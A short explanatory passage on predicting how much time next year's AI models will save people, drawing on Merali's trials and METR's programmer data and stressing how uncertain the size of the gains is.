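The safest prediction is that next year's models will save people time on tasks like those they already use AI for. Both of Merali's trials support this, and METR believes its programmers have sped up since early 2025. The amount of time saved is much less certain, because the trend behind Merali's figure is compatible with anything from almost no yearly improvement to twice the estimate. Predicting whether future models will improve the quality of people's work requires separate evidence for each kind of task.
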